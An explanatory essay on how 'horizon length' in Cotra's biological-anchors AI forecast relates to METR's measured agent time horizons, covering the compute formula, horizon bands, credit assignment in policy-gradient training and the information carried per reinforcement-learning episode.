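# Horizon length in AI forecasts and the measured growth in the tasks agents complete

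## What "horizon" means in forecasts and in measurements

People who forecast artificial intelligence use the word "horizon" for the length of a task, but they measure that length in several ways. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report on when AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her "biological anchors" model used the human brain and its evolution as reference points, and allowed for the possibility that long tasks take vastly more computation to learn than short ones. In 2025 METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems, began publishing measurements of how long a software task an AI agent can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months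 since 2019.

Whether growth that fast undermines the 2020 assumption, as it appears to, depends on how the horizon in Cotra's model relates to the horizon on METR's graph. The two differ more than their shared name suggests.

### How an agent learns

An agent is a model with tools that let it open files or run programs. Developers train today's agents in two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gets a correction for every prediction. In reinforcement learning, the model acts, something scores the result, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the start to the final score, and an agent's episode may contain hundreds of actions.

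An agent can receive a score, or reward, at any point in a task. An outcome reward comes once, for the final result. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) writes it as a function that returns 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it did not. That leaves the problem of credit assignment, which is working out which of many earlier actions caused the success or failure. Developers of coding agents typically test the patch, or finished change to the code, and apply that one result to the whole attempt. According to *SWE-MILE* (2026), this makes it hard to identify the useful steps in a failed attempt or the wasted ones in a successful attempt. *ProCAP* (2026) still describes credit assignment as a bottleneck where sparse final rewards dominate.

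All of this costs computation. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and the total FLOP in a training run measures its compute.

### One repair, measured two ways

Suppose a payment program loses one order in ten thousand. A skilled engineer who had never seen the code would need eight hours to find and fix the fault. An agent reads files, runs the program, edits the code, reruns the program, and submits a patch after 300 actions and 50 minutes. A test program then returns pass or fail, and this result is the agent's only reward.

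The episode length is 300 actions. One could also count tokens or, as *Elastic Horizon* does, turns. All these counts depend on the agent as well as the task. A clumsier agent might need 900 actions for the payment fault, even though the fault would be no harder. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) separates the length a task requires from the length a run reaches, since repeated failures can stretch a twenty-operation task to eighty. In its running example, the agent takes 98 actions over 22 minutes, but only two of them, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, change anything outside the agent.

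The discount rate, written γ, limits how far ahead the training algorithm counts rewards. A reward that comes k actions later counts for γ^k of its value. When the algorithm evaluates the first action, a reward at action 300 counts for only about 5% of its value if γ is 0.99, and in full if γ is 1. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, convert γ to a number of steps h with the formula γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1), so 0.99 corresponds to 199 steps.

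In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Cotra similarly said that the discount rates for Atari games in 2015 implied a horizon of seven seconds, while those for Dota and StarCraft in 2020 implied five to ten minutes. But γ sets only an upper limit on the horizon. Hilton and colleagues speculate that the horizon in a more general sense depends on how long rewards lag behind whatever the agent is currently learning, and that lag may be much shorter than the limit γ sets.

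METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* instead defines an agent's time horizon as the task length, in human expert working time, at which the agent is expected to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR finds that point by fitting a curve to the agent's successes and failures on tasks of many lengths. The eight hours are therefore the length of the repair task. They are the agent's 50% time horizon only if its fitted curve crosses 50% at eight hours, which one successful patch cannot establish.

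An agent with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. For example, a GPT-5 agent had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The calculation does not use the agent's 50 minutes. METR reports that when agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write the code in one go and have less to look up. METR also excludes tasks that are long only because they combine many separate tasks. For example, it treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's example of a multi-hour task is debugging in which each fix exposes a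 new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. The payment fault is meant to be this kind of task.

An eight-hour repair is not unusually long by 2026 standards. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, gave an estimate of about 12 hours for the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

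### Effective horizon length

In Cotra's 2020 forecasting model, effective horizon length describes learning. It is how much experience an AI model must process, on average, before one can tell with a given confidence whether a small change to the model helps or hurts. The unit is the subjective second, the amount of processing that corresponds to one second of human thought or experience. In Cotra's example, which the research group Epoch AI repeats in its 2022 guide to the report, a subjective second for a language model is three or four words, about what a person reads in a second.

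In the interview with Filan, Cotra explained the idea more simply, in terms of what counts as one data point. A language model gets feedback immediately after predicting each word. A StarCraft model may play for ten minutes before the game produces a win or a loss. A student may work on a maths problem for an hour before checking the answer in the back of the book. At the far end is evolution, where a data point is an animal's life over several years and whether it reproduced. Cotra's three main scenarios together cover effective horizon lengths from one subjective second to one billion, or about 32 years. Epoch AI reports that she regarded the effective horizon length as the largest uncertainty in the model.

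If the model learns nothing from repairing the payment fault until the verdict arrives, the whole episode is one data point. The repair takes an expert eight hours, so the horizon is 28,800 subjective seconds if the agent's processing is equivalent to the expert's thinking. It might not be equivalent. If the agent reads and writes 50,000 words during the repair, at three and a half words per subjective second, the horizon is about 14,000 seconds, or four hours. A factor of two hardly matters in a range this wide, but two other considerations can change the estimate much more.

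One is noise. A small change to the model might raise its success rate on such repairs from 50% to 51%. Each version would need about 5,000 attempts before the expected gap even equaled its standard error. Training algorithms do not test changes one at a time, but the definition, taken literally, refers to the amount of experience needed to tell the two versions apart. The two versions' 10,000 attempts, at 28,800 subjective seconds each, would total nearly 300 million subjective seconds, or nine years.

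Cotra's use of the term was narrower than that. She told Filan in their interview that she preferred to separate noise from horizon. An image classifier that got feedback on only half its answers would need more training images, but it could process them all in parallel. Making a pot of coffee, by contrast, takes several steps that must happen in order, but the result is perfectly clear. She was willing to assume that the noise in future tasks would resemble the noise in the tasks she was extrapolating from, but she would not assume the same of the horizon, which was visibly growing. Yet the definition in her report lists sparse rewards, noisy proxies and chance among the things that lengthen the effective horizon. The definitions in the report and the interview can therefore give different horizon lengths for the same task.

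Feedback during a task shortens the effective horizon. If twenty tests cover the payment fault and the agent is rewarded for each one it gets to pass, it receives a signal about every 15 actions. VeRPO, a method that *SWE-MILE* reviews, rewards individual tests in this way for function-sized programs. Cotra also allowed that proxy rewards can make a naturally long task easier to learn. With such rewards, the effective horizon of the repair might be under half an hour. It could be even shorter for any part of debugging the model learned in pretraining, where feedback comes with every token.

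A task with a fixed episode length of 300 actions and a fixed human duration of eight hours can therefore have an effective horizon of under half an hour or of nine years, depending on how the rewards are arranged, how noisy they are and what the model knew beforehand. Neither the episode length nor the human duration captures these factors. Hilton and colleagues, who varied the discount horizon directly, make a similar distinction, noting that Cotra's quantity also includes reward sparsity and noise. They say it is not entirely clear how to quantify those in general.

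### From the cost of training to METR's graph

If a model can learn eight-hour tasks only from whole eight-hour episodes, each serving as a single data point, then measured time horizons should rise only with very large increases in training compute. Cotra's 2020 model multiplies training compute by the effective horizon length, other things equal. Going from data points of one subjective second to data points of eight hours, or 28,800 seconds, therefore requires 28,800 times the compute. Going from one minute to eight hours would still require 480 times the compute per data point.

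*Beyond The Last Horizon*, a post from AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario AI 2027, draws this connection explicitly. Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, lists it among the posts he wrote or co-wrote. The post begins with the question of why AI systems should have time horizons at all. A poor human programmer writes bad programs whether they are short or long. People usually do better on a hard task when they have more time, whereas an AI system stops improving on a task beyond its horizon.

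The post bases its explanation on Cotra's definition, from the earliest discussion of horizons its writers knew of. Models train overwhelmingly on very short tasks, "maybe 90% next-token prediction", because those are cheap and easy to grade. A model can't practise founding a company a billion times a day, and even a billion video games at ten hours each would take ten billion hours. People need less practice because they learn from fewer examples and because evolution did some of the training in advance. AI developers can improve data efficiency, add longer tasks and scale up pretraining, but the pace is limited, and the post uses METR's seven-month doubling to measure it.

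This is a reasonable hypothesis, though the post offers no training data to support it, and the percentages are guesses. The argument also has a gap, acknowledged in a footnote, because the post's notion of a horizon differs somewhat from Cotra's. It is closer to that of Richard Ngo, who proposed rating an AI system by comparing it with knowledgeable people who have a set time for the task, such as a month. When METR announced its measure in 2025, it likewise called the measure similar to Ngo's idea and mentioned Cotra's report only as other prior work. Ngo's measure describes how well a system performs and implies nothing about how much training that performance required.

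Because of that gap, METR's results test the 2020 assumption only indirectly. The headline trend plots time horizon against calendar time and does not include compute. A seven-month doubling multiplies the time horizon by about 3.3 a year, so a developer whose relevant training compute grew at least that fast could have stayed on the trend even if the compute needed rose in proportion to task length. We would need to know how much compute developers used before counting the trend as evidence against Cotra's assumption.

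One also has to know what the agents trained on. An agent that completes an eight-hour repair may never have trained on one. It may have become more reliable at short steps and strung more together. An agent that makes an unrecoverable error on one action in 433 will complete 300 actions about half the time, and halving that error rate doubles the number of actions it can complete at that success rate. In that case the agent did not learn "only from whole eight-hour episodes," and fast growth in time horizons is little evidence of what training on such episodes would have required.

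METR's tasks are also self-contained and can be scored by a program. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) points out that anything a program can grade can also serve as a training environment. Developers can most easily supply frequent feedback and keep effective horizons short on tasks like these, so the measurements cover the kind of work where Cotra's assumption was least likely to matter.

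Human completion time is also an uneven measure of how difficult tasks are for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though each is a tenfold increase. If the resources needed rose smoothly with difficulty, the first increase would take far fewer than the second, regardless of episode length.

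## How the biological anchors model turned horizon length into a compute cost

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated when a developer could first afford to train a transformative AI (TAI) model, meaning a single model that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if copies of it ran everywhere. The economy would then double in about two and a half years instead of 25.

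She told Filan that forecasters in the 1990s, such as Ray Kurzweil, asked when a computer as powerful as the human brain would become cheap, and arrived at dates between 2010 and 2030. She thought they had underestimated the resources needed to find the program that such a computer would have to run. With neural networks, finding the program means training, and the computation required depends partly on how long the model must act before it gets useful feedback.

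For each year up to 2100, Cotra's model therefore compares the compute needed to train TAI, which falls as algorithms improve, with the compute a developer could buy, which rises as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. Cotra was very unsure how much compute training would need, so she gave it as a probability distribution. The chance that TAI is affordable in a given year is the share of that distribution within the developer's budget.

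### Six anchors

The requirement for 2020 combines six estimates, or anchors, each based on something in biology.

- The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a human brain does from birth to age 32, about 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised this about a thousandfold, partly because AI models were already training on far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime. After she discounted amounts that developers could already afford, the median was about 10^28.
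- The evolution anchor counts the computation in the nervous systems of all animals since the first neurons, about 10^41 FLOP.
- The genome anchor assumes a model that does about as much computation per second as a brain but has only as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. With a horizon of one to 32 years, its median is about 3 × 10^33 FLOP.
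- The three neural network anchors also start from the brain's computation per second, but give the model as many parameters as an ordinary neural network of that size would have. They assume short, medium and long effective horizon lengths.

She gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 5%, the genome and evolution anchors 10% each, and the neural network anchors a combined 65%. The last 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low, in which case she assumed that TAI would not arrive this century. Since the neural network anchors share every input except the horizon, the differences between their compute estimates show how much training compute the model adds for longer tasks.

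### The formula

For the neural network anchors, the compute needed for training is

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second. Cotra's central estimate for the brain was 10^15 FLOP per second. She multiplied that by ten, mainly because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones, so F is about 10^16.

P is the number of parameters. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run, and Cotra expected a transformative model to run between once every ten seconds and ten times a second. Her central value for P was 3 × 10^14.

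Training requires K × P^α data points, where P is the number of parameters and α sets how fast the need for data grows with model size. Cotra's central value for α was 0.8, so doubling the parameters multiplies the data by about 1.7. In a worked example, she set the constant K to 1,700.

H is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds per data point. The formula multiplies by H, so a horizon ten times longer requires ten times the compute. Compute rises faster with model size, because a larger model does more work on each data point and also needs more data points. Making the model ten times larger multiplies the compute by about 63. But H still had a large effect on the forecast because its plausible range spanned a factor of a billion. Cotra told Filan that only the estimate of the brain's computing power mattered more.

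With a horizon of 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds, the central values give roughly 2 × 10^35 FLOP. Cotra's own median for that horizon was about 3 × 10^34. Her model multiplied whole probability distributions, so a hand calculation with rounded inputs won't match it exactly. The factor of seven between the two results is small compared with the range of her estimates of the requirement, which span about 22 orders of magnitude.

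An early reader of the draft found H confusing. Cotra defined H as an amount of data but measured it in subjective seconds, and in the formula it is subjective seconds per data point. One can convert data into seconds by asking how long a person would take to process it, but the reader considered this a leap of faith. The reader also asked why H was defined in terms of small changes to the model when the formula uses only the length of a data point.

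The units in the formula do cancel, leaving FLOP. A bigger problem is that the definition and the formula don't match, so noise can be counted twice. The scaling law that supplies K and α comes from existing training runs, so it already includes the noise in their feedback. If noise also lengthens H, as the written definition allows, the formula counts it again. Cotra gave Filan a narrower meaning that leaves noise out, which avoids the double counting. H remained difficult to measure under either meaning, and *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a later post on work at Epoch AI, gives that as one reason to doubt that forecasters can use it.

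### The three horizon bands

Cotra divided horizon lengths from one second to a billion seconds into three bands, "somewhat arbitrarily" in her words. Each band covers a thousandfold range, and she treated every doubling of the horizon within a band as equally likely. One second matches the shortest tasks on which developers were training models in 2020. A billion seconds is longer than human ancestors took to grow up and reproduce.

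| Band | Horizon (subjective time) | Central horizon | Weight | Median FLOP needed in 2020 | Requirement halves every | Median FLOP needed by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 20% | 10^31 | 3 years | 3 × 10^29 |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 3 × 10^31 |
| Long | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year | 15% | 10^38 | 2 years | 10^34 |

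Cotra's text starts the long band at 8.8 hours, apparently by mistake, since that is the middle of the medium band and would make the two overlap. Epoch AI gives the short band 15% and the long band 20%, while the report gives them 20% and 15%. Cotra warned that the estimates were "very much in flux" when she posted the work in September 2020, in *Draft report on AI timelines*. The medians are also rounded, and they rise about 3,000-fold from one band to the next, although the central horizon rises only a thousandfold.

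The halving times describe algorithmic progress, meaning improvements that let developers get the same result with less compute. Cotra based them mainly on Hernandez and Brown (2020), who found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved about every 16 months. She chose a slower pace because researchers could not yet optimise directly for a transformative task, the way they can for an image benchmark (quoted in Alexander, 2026, *What Happened With Bio Anchors*). She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

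She assumed that algorithmic progress would eventually run out, and that there was more room for it at longer horizons. As a result, even though H stays fixed, the medium band needs about 3,000 times as much compute as the short band in 2020 but only about 100 times as much by 2100.

Cotra also lowered the probability that TAI would require only as much compute as companies could already have bought. If 10^23 FLOP, about what DeepMind used to train its StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, had been enough for TAI, someone would probably have built it. She ruled out anything below that level and reduced the probability of larger amounts, with the reduction shrinking as compute rose to 10^27 FLOP. This removed about 10% of the short band's probability and almost none of the other two bands'.

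### Why the horizon might be years

The case for long horizons starts from how slowly neural networks learn. Cotra pointed out that professional StarCraft and Dota players generally train for a few years. AlphaStar trained on 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft, and OpenAI's Dota system trained on 7,000. The language model GPT-3 processed about 3,000 years' worth of reading and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job that uses language.

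Cotra doubted that a model that learned this slowly could transform the economy by itself. To replace workers across many jobs, it would have to learn new skills on the job. To speed up research more than tenfold, it would have to master ideas that were not in its training data, with little help from human researchers, who could not keep up. Researchers had used stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, for decades without making it dramatically more efficient with data, and she thought they were unlikely to design by hand a method that learned as efficiently as people do.

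Cotra expected developers to use meta-learning instead, in which the slow method trains a model that has its own, faster way of learning. This requires a long horizon because the only way to find out which of two models is better at learning a skill is to let both try to learn it. People and other animals probably got their ability to learn from natural selection, with generations that lasted months or years, so she took a horizon of similar length as her starting guess.

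Cotra estimated the cost of training a model to learn new video games as fast as people do. She noted that a person typically needs several hours of play to learn an unfamiliar game well, and she set the horizon at one subjective hour, or 3,600 seconds. She assumed a model between a bee and a mouse in brain size, with 3 billion parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. Training it would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or $200 million at an optimistic 2020 price. (Her printed calculation uses 10^11 for the parameter count, which would give about 17 times as much, but her total matches 3 billion.) She concluded that it was no surprise nobody had trained such a model, since it would not be worth $200 million.

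This shows that the slow progress of meta-learning was compatible with Cotra's framework, but it isn't much evidence for year-long horizons. The argument from evolution is also weakened by the fact that natural selection had to wait for animals to reproduce, while a developer can test a learner on a ten-minute task. Whether learning quickly over ten minutes carries over to learning over a year is an open question. Cotra herself called the generation-length estimate "naive" and said the real horizon could be much shorter.

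She did sketch what training over such horizons might involve. Many copies of an agent could compete and cooperate in a simulated world, with each episode lasting several subjective years. Or a model could try to prove a theorem or write a novel for a few subjective years, perhaps a few hours of real time, before a person judged the result. To finish in a reasonable time, the model would have to run thousands of times faster than a person thinks.

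### Why minutes might be enough

Cotra thought that models trained over short horizons could probably automate, or make much more efficient, more than 5% of the work people do, measured by economic value. Her main example was customer service. A developer could train a model on text from the internet, then on transcripts of calls, and finally on ratings of the model's own calls. The horizon would be at most the length of a call, and probably much shorter, because most of the difficulty lies in producing sensible English and most replies depend only on what the customer has just said. She suggested that a developer could train a coding model similarly, by rewarding code that runs or passes tests.

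A task with distant consequences might not need a long horizon either. Adults reward children for brushing their teeth long before the benefits show, and human overseers could reward a model's early steps in the same way. A model could also learn short steps of reasoning, chain many of them together to reach a hard decision, and then learn to imitate the result directly. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by a version of this method. Some skills might extend to longer problems, as the rules of arithmetic do to longer numbers. When the consequences of an action take months to appear, the model may not have to run during the wait, and running the environment should take much less compute than running the model.

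Another possibility is that the long-range part of a task is easy to learn. Cotra imagined a simulated body that gets a reward only if it keeps moving left for 10,000 steps. Controlling the body is complicated, but the feedback on it comes quickly. "Keep going left" is a very simple rule that takes a long time to test. If learning to move takes, say, 1,000 data points of one step each, and learning the direction takes one data point of 10,000 steps, the average horizon is (1,000 × 1 + 1 × 10,000) / 1,001, or about 11 steps. Her real example was OpenAI's Dota system. A game lasts about 20 minutes, but the system played very well with a horizon she put at about two minutes, because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

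A training run's effective horizon therefore depends on how many of its data points have to be long. Some people Cotra spoke to thought that almost all of the compute would go to learning to predict what comes next, which gives constant feedback. In that case the horizon would be short. But if even 1% of the data points had to last a year, the average would be at least 1% of a year, or nearly four days. To keep the average within the short band, no more than about one data point in 30,000 could last a year.

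She also tried a model in which each timescale takes a fixed share of the data left over by the shorter ones. Nobody had measured that share. At 80%, the effective horizon is 15 minutes. At 20%, it is 4.4 years, which requires about 150,000 times as much compute.

Cotra began the project inclined to think that long data points would dominate, and ended it very uncertain. She gave the medium band the most weight because she thought some combination of these shortcuts could plausibly reduce a horizon of several months to hours or days. Reducing it to minutes seemed less likely to her, at least in 2020. She expected developers to get better at shortening horizons, and wrote that a more accurate model would make short horizons more probable over time, though her own model kept the weights fixed.

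### From a longer horizon to a later date

Suppose everything else stays the same and the horizon rises a thousandfold, from 32 seconds to 8.8 hours. The compute needed rises a thousandfold too. To turn that into a delay, one needs the growth rate of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Alexander puts the growth that Cotra expected at about 3.6 times a year. The delay is then

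ln(1,000) / ln(3.6) = 6.91 / 1.28 ≈ 5.4 years

At this rate, each tenfold increase in the horizon takes 1.8 years, and the full range from one second to a billion seconds takes about 16. A doubling takes six and a half months, close to the seven-month doubling METR found in its early measurements. However, METR's time horizon is a different quantity, and developers would also want to use some of the extra compute to train larger models.

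Cotra's own assumptions for the years after 2025 imply slower growth than 3.6 times a year. According to Epoch AI, she assumes that spending on the largest training run doubles every two years and the price of computation halves every two and a half. If the compute needed for training also halves every two years, effective compute grows about 2.6 times a year, and a thousandfold longer horizon delays the forecast by about seven years.

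Cotra capped spending on a training run at 1% of the GDP of the largest country, and expected the price of computation to stop falling after a millionfold improvement. Growth in training compute would slow as these limits approached, so the same increase in horizon length adds more years to the forecast if the extra compute has to be bought late in the century.

A rough calculation with the medians in the table starts from 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2020 and a $1 billion training run in 2025, and assumes GDP grows 3% a year. The short band becomes affordable around 2036, the medium band around 2044 and the long band around 2063. Each step up requires about 3,000 times as much compute by 2020 standards, but the first takes eight years and the second 19. The second takes longer because spending reaches its cap around 2042 and the long band's algorithmic gains run out about five years later. After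 that, affordable compute grows only about 1.36 times a year, so a thousandfold increase takes more than 22 years. Cotra's curves flatten gradually instead of stopping suddenly, which would make these dates somewhat later.

The full model, with all the anchors and their uncertainty, gave a median date of 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Epoch AI reports probabilities of about 8% for TAI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled the 2050 median and a probability of roughly 15% by 2036, but she had since moved her own median to about 2040.

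The median did not depend much on how she weighted the horizons. She told Filan that it was similar if she weighted all six anchors equally, or if she used only the three neural network anchors and weighted those equally. Weighting all six equally did considerably change the probability of TAI within five or ten years. That probability mattered more than the median to Open Philanthropy, which was deciding how much to spend on AI risk and how soon.

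## Why credit assignment was expected to make long tasks expensive

Cotra's formula multiplies training compute by the horizon because an agent that gets one score per episode has to finish the episode before it can learn from it. Reinforcement learning researchers had another reason to expect long tasks to need more compute. When one score covers hundreds of actions, the score doesn't show which of them led to it, so training may take more episodes as well as longer ones. Cotra's formula doesn't include the increase in episodes, since it uses the same number of data points at every horizon.

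### One update, step by step

Developers train language-model agents mostly with variants of the policy gradient method. An agent chooses its actions using a policy, which gives every possible next action a probability in each situation. Each update to the policy has four steps.

1. The agent attempts the task, drawing each action at random according to those probabilities.
2. A program scores the result, for example 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
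3. For every action in the episode, the algorithm works out which small change to the model's parameters would make that action more likely in the same situation.
4. The algorithm adds up all these changes, multiplies the total by the score, and moves the parameters a little way in that direction.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, write the result as

ĝ = r × Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

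Here r is the score, π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability of action aₜ in situation sₜ, and ∇ log π is the parameter change from step 3. The sum runs over all T actions in the episode.

If the agent repairs the payment fault, all 300 of its actions become more likely, including any spent reading the wrong file. Over many episodes, the changes to actions that don't matter cancel out. If it makes no difference whether the agent opens file A or file B first, some successful episodes will make A more likely and others B. A useful action appears in more of the successes, so its probability rises. The average of ĝ over many episodes therefore points in exactly the right direction, but a single episode may provide very little information.

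### Why the noise grows with the number of actions

Suppose a task consists of 300 choices between two options. The agent picks at random each time, and only one of the choices affects whether it succeeds, so half its episodes succeed. The algorithm counts a success as +0.5 and a failure as −0.5, so that a failure makes the actions in that episode less likely.

Every episode pushes the choice that matters in the right direction and each of the other 299 choices equally hard in a random direction. The squares of independent random pushes add up, so the squared noise in one episode is 299 times the squared signal. Averaging over n episodes divides that ratio by n, so the noise falls to the size of the signal after 299 episodes. With 3,000 choices, this would take 2,999 episodes.

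Wei and colleagues prove more generally that the variance of the estimate is at most C × T, where C caps the average squared size of each action's term. They assume that the score stays between 0 and 1 and that C doesn't grow, however long the task is. To get from variance to the number of episodes, they also assume that the true gradient never falls below some fixed size. The noise relative to the signal, and so the number of episodes needed per update, then grows at most in proportion to T. If rewards accumulate during the episode instead of being capped, the standard bound on the variance grows as T³.

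These are upper bounds, so the real growth could be slower. *VL Norm* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025) measured the gradients from 128 answers that a 7-billion-parameter model gave to one maths question and found roughly linear growth.

If the noise grows in proportion to length, a task with ten times as many actions needs ten times as many episodes, each ten times as long, and so 100 times the compute. Cotra's formula would give a factor of ten, unless the horizon also includes the noise, as the written definition allows.

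### Baselines, critics and discounting

The 0.5 subtracted from the score in the example is a simple baseline, the expected score against which each result is compared. Without it, the agent would need 599 episodes instead of 299. *Group Policy Gradient* (2025) gives the general rule that a baseline can depend on anything that happened before an action and the estimate will still be right on average.

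GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which became popular after DeepSeek used it to train its R1 model, runs several attempts at the same task and uses their average score as the baseline. Every action in an attempt still gets the same credit, so the 299 random pushes remain.

A learned value function, or critic, can remove this noise. It is usually a second neural network that predicts the final score from any point in the episode. If the predicted chance of passing rises from 30% to 60% after an action, that action gets credit for the difference. An irrelevant action leaves the prediction unchanged and gets no credit. A perfect critic would eliminate all the noise in the example.

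Real critics learn from the same final scores, and they make mistakes. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) introduced a setting, λ, that controls how much the algorithm relies on the critic. At λ = 1, the algorithm uses the actual result, with the critic only as a baseline. Lower values reduce noise but let the critic's errors bias the update, and Wei and colleagues point out that larger batches of episodes can't average away that bias. Long episodes make the problem worse. With λ = 0.95 and 300 actions, the actual result has a weight of 0.95^299, or about two in ten million, in the credit for the first action. The rest depends on the critic's predictions during the episode. Some newer methods therefore raise λ as episodes get longer.

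Discounting reduces noise by giving distant rewards less weight. Hilton and colleagues analysed a simplified task with independent steps and found that the discount horizon affects learning there only by changing how noisy the credit is. But discounting biases the estimate even if the critic is perfect, and when the only reward comes at the end, it also removes most of the credit for early actions.

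Another standard improvement is to stop crediting actions for rewards that came before them. According to *Sample Efficient Policy Gradient Methods with Recursive Variance Reduction* (2019), this makes the variance independent of the horizon when rewards are discounted. It doesn't help an agent that receives a single reward for the outcome, because that reward comes after every action.

### Rare success and slow episodes

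Discussions of long tasks often conflate noisy credit assignment with two other difficulties: rare success and the time and compute each episode takes.

Suppose a task has 50 steps and the agent must get all of them right. An agent with a 90% chance of getting each step right succeeds 0.9^50 of the time, or about 0.5%, while one with a 99% chance succeeds about 61% of the time. A success means that every step was right, so the algorithm should make all 50 more likely, and there is no noise in the credit. But the weaker agent has to attempt the task about 194 times for each success.

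If reliability per step stays the same, the success rate falls exponentially as the task gets longer. At 100 steps, an agent that is 90% reliable per step succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts, while one that is 99% reliable succeeds 37% of the time. Rare success can therefore increase the number of training attempts needed far more than noisy credit does, but a modest improvement in reliability can remove most of that increase. This makes a model's success rate after pretraining very important.

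Rare success also weakens the learning signal for each step. *LongRLVR* (2026) analyses models that must find several relevant passages in a long text. It proves that when only the final answer is rewarded, the learning signal for finding one passage is at most proportional to the chance that the model has found enough of the others for that passage to matter. Similarly, in the 50-step task, getting one more step right leads to a reward only if the other 49 succeed, which happens 0.6% of the time for the 90% agent and 61% for the 99% agent. So Wei and colleagues' assumption that the true gradient doesn't shrink can fail when tasks get longer and reliability doesn't improve.

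GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score. If the 90% agent makes 16 attempts at the 50-step task, there is a 92% chance that they all fail.

The third cost is computation, which grows with the length of the episode even if the agent always succeeds and the critic is perfect. The model has to generate the episode one token at a time. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post, notes that this is much more expensive than processing existing text, because memory speed limits generation.

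Developers can run thousands of episodes in parallel, but each one still takes just as long to finish. If every update had to wait for new 50-minute repairs, 1,000 updates would take almost 35 days. Using episodes from older versions of the model would shorten the wait, but according to the post, even moderately outdated episodes can destabilise the training of language models.

The three problems need different solutions. A better critic reduces noisy credit but can't help an agent that never succeeds. Starting with easier tasks can make success more common, without shortening a 50-minute episode.

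### The information in one episode

In 2025, Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that reinforcement learning is inefficient because each episode gives the model so little information. If an agent passes with probability p, a pass-or-fail result carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

The maximum is one bit, at a 50% success rate. At 0.1%, the two terms are about 0.010 and 0.0014, for a total of 0.011 bits. The length of the episode doesn't appear in the formula, so these figures are the same whether an episode has ten actions or ten million. But in a longer episode, the agent has to do more to get the same information.

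In the 50-step task, the result gives 0.047 bits of information if the agent succeeds at 90% of steps and 0.97 bits if it succeeds at 99%. At 99.9%, the information falls to 0.28 bits because the agent nearly always passes, so training for very high reliability also yields little information per episode.

Ord compared this with pretraining in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. A token of text can give a model up to about 16 bits of information early in pretraining, and about three bits for most of it. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a maths competition, so reinforcement learning there yields less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, Ord guessed that an episode might need a million output tokens. That would make reinforcement learning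 around a million times less informative than pretraining for the same compute.

Ord acknowledged that these are limits on what a model could learn, which may differ from what it does learn. Scores for partial success could provide more than one bit, and some bits are more useful than others. He expected reinforcement learning to keep producing deep skill in the areas that developers trained on, but with less of the broad, unplanned improvement that came from pretraining. He didn't conclude that it would fail on long tasks. Patel emphasised that a model needs a reasonable success rate before reinforcement learning can teach it much.

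*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* replies that the few bits a model gets from reinforcement learning all concern whether it did the task, while most of what it learns from predicting text has little to do with any particular task. The post says reinforcement learning often produces strong gains within as few as ten updates because the pretrained model is already strong and needs only a small, precise adjustment. It agrees with Patel that reinforcement learning couldn't teach a model language from scratch.

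The post is explicitly speculative, and one of its main pieces of evidence is weaker than it looks. Training a model to imitate its own successful episodes gives it feedback on every token, yet works less well than reinforcement learning. The post concludes from this that the objective matters more than the amount of feedback. But if success scores 1, failure scores 0, and there is no baseline, the policy gradient is the same as the gradient for imitating successful episodes, because the failures are multiplied by zero. Any advantage of reinforcement learning must then come from something else, such as learning from failures.

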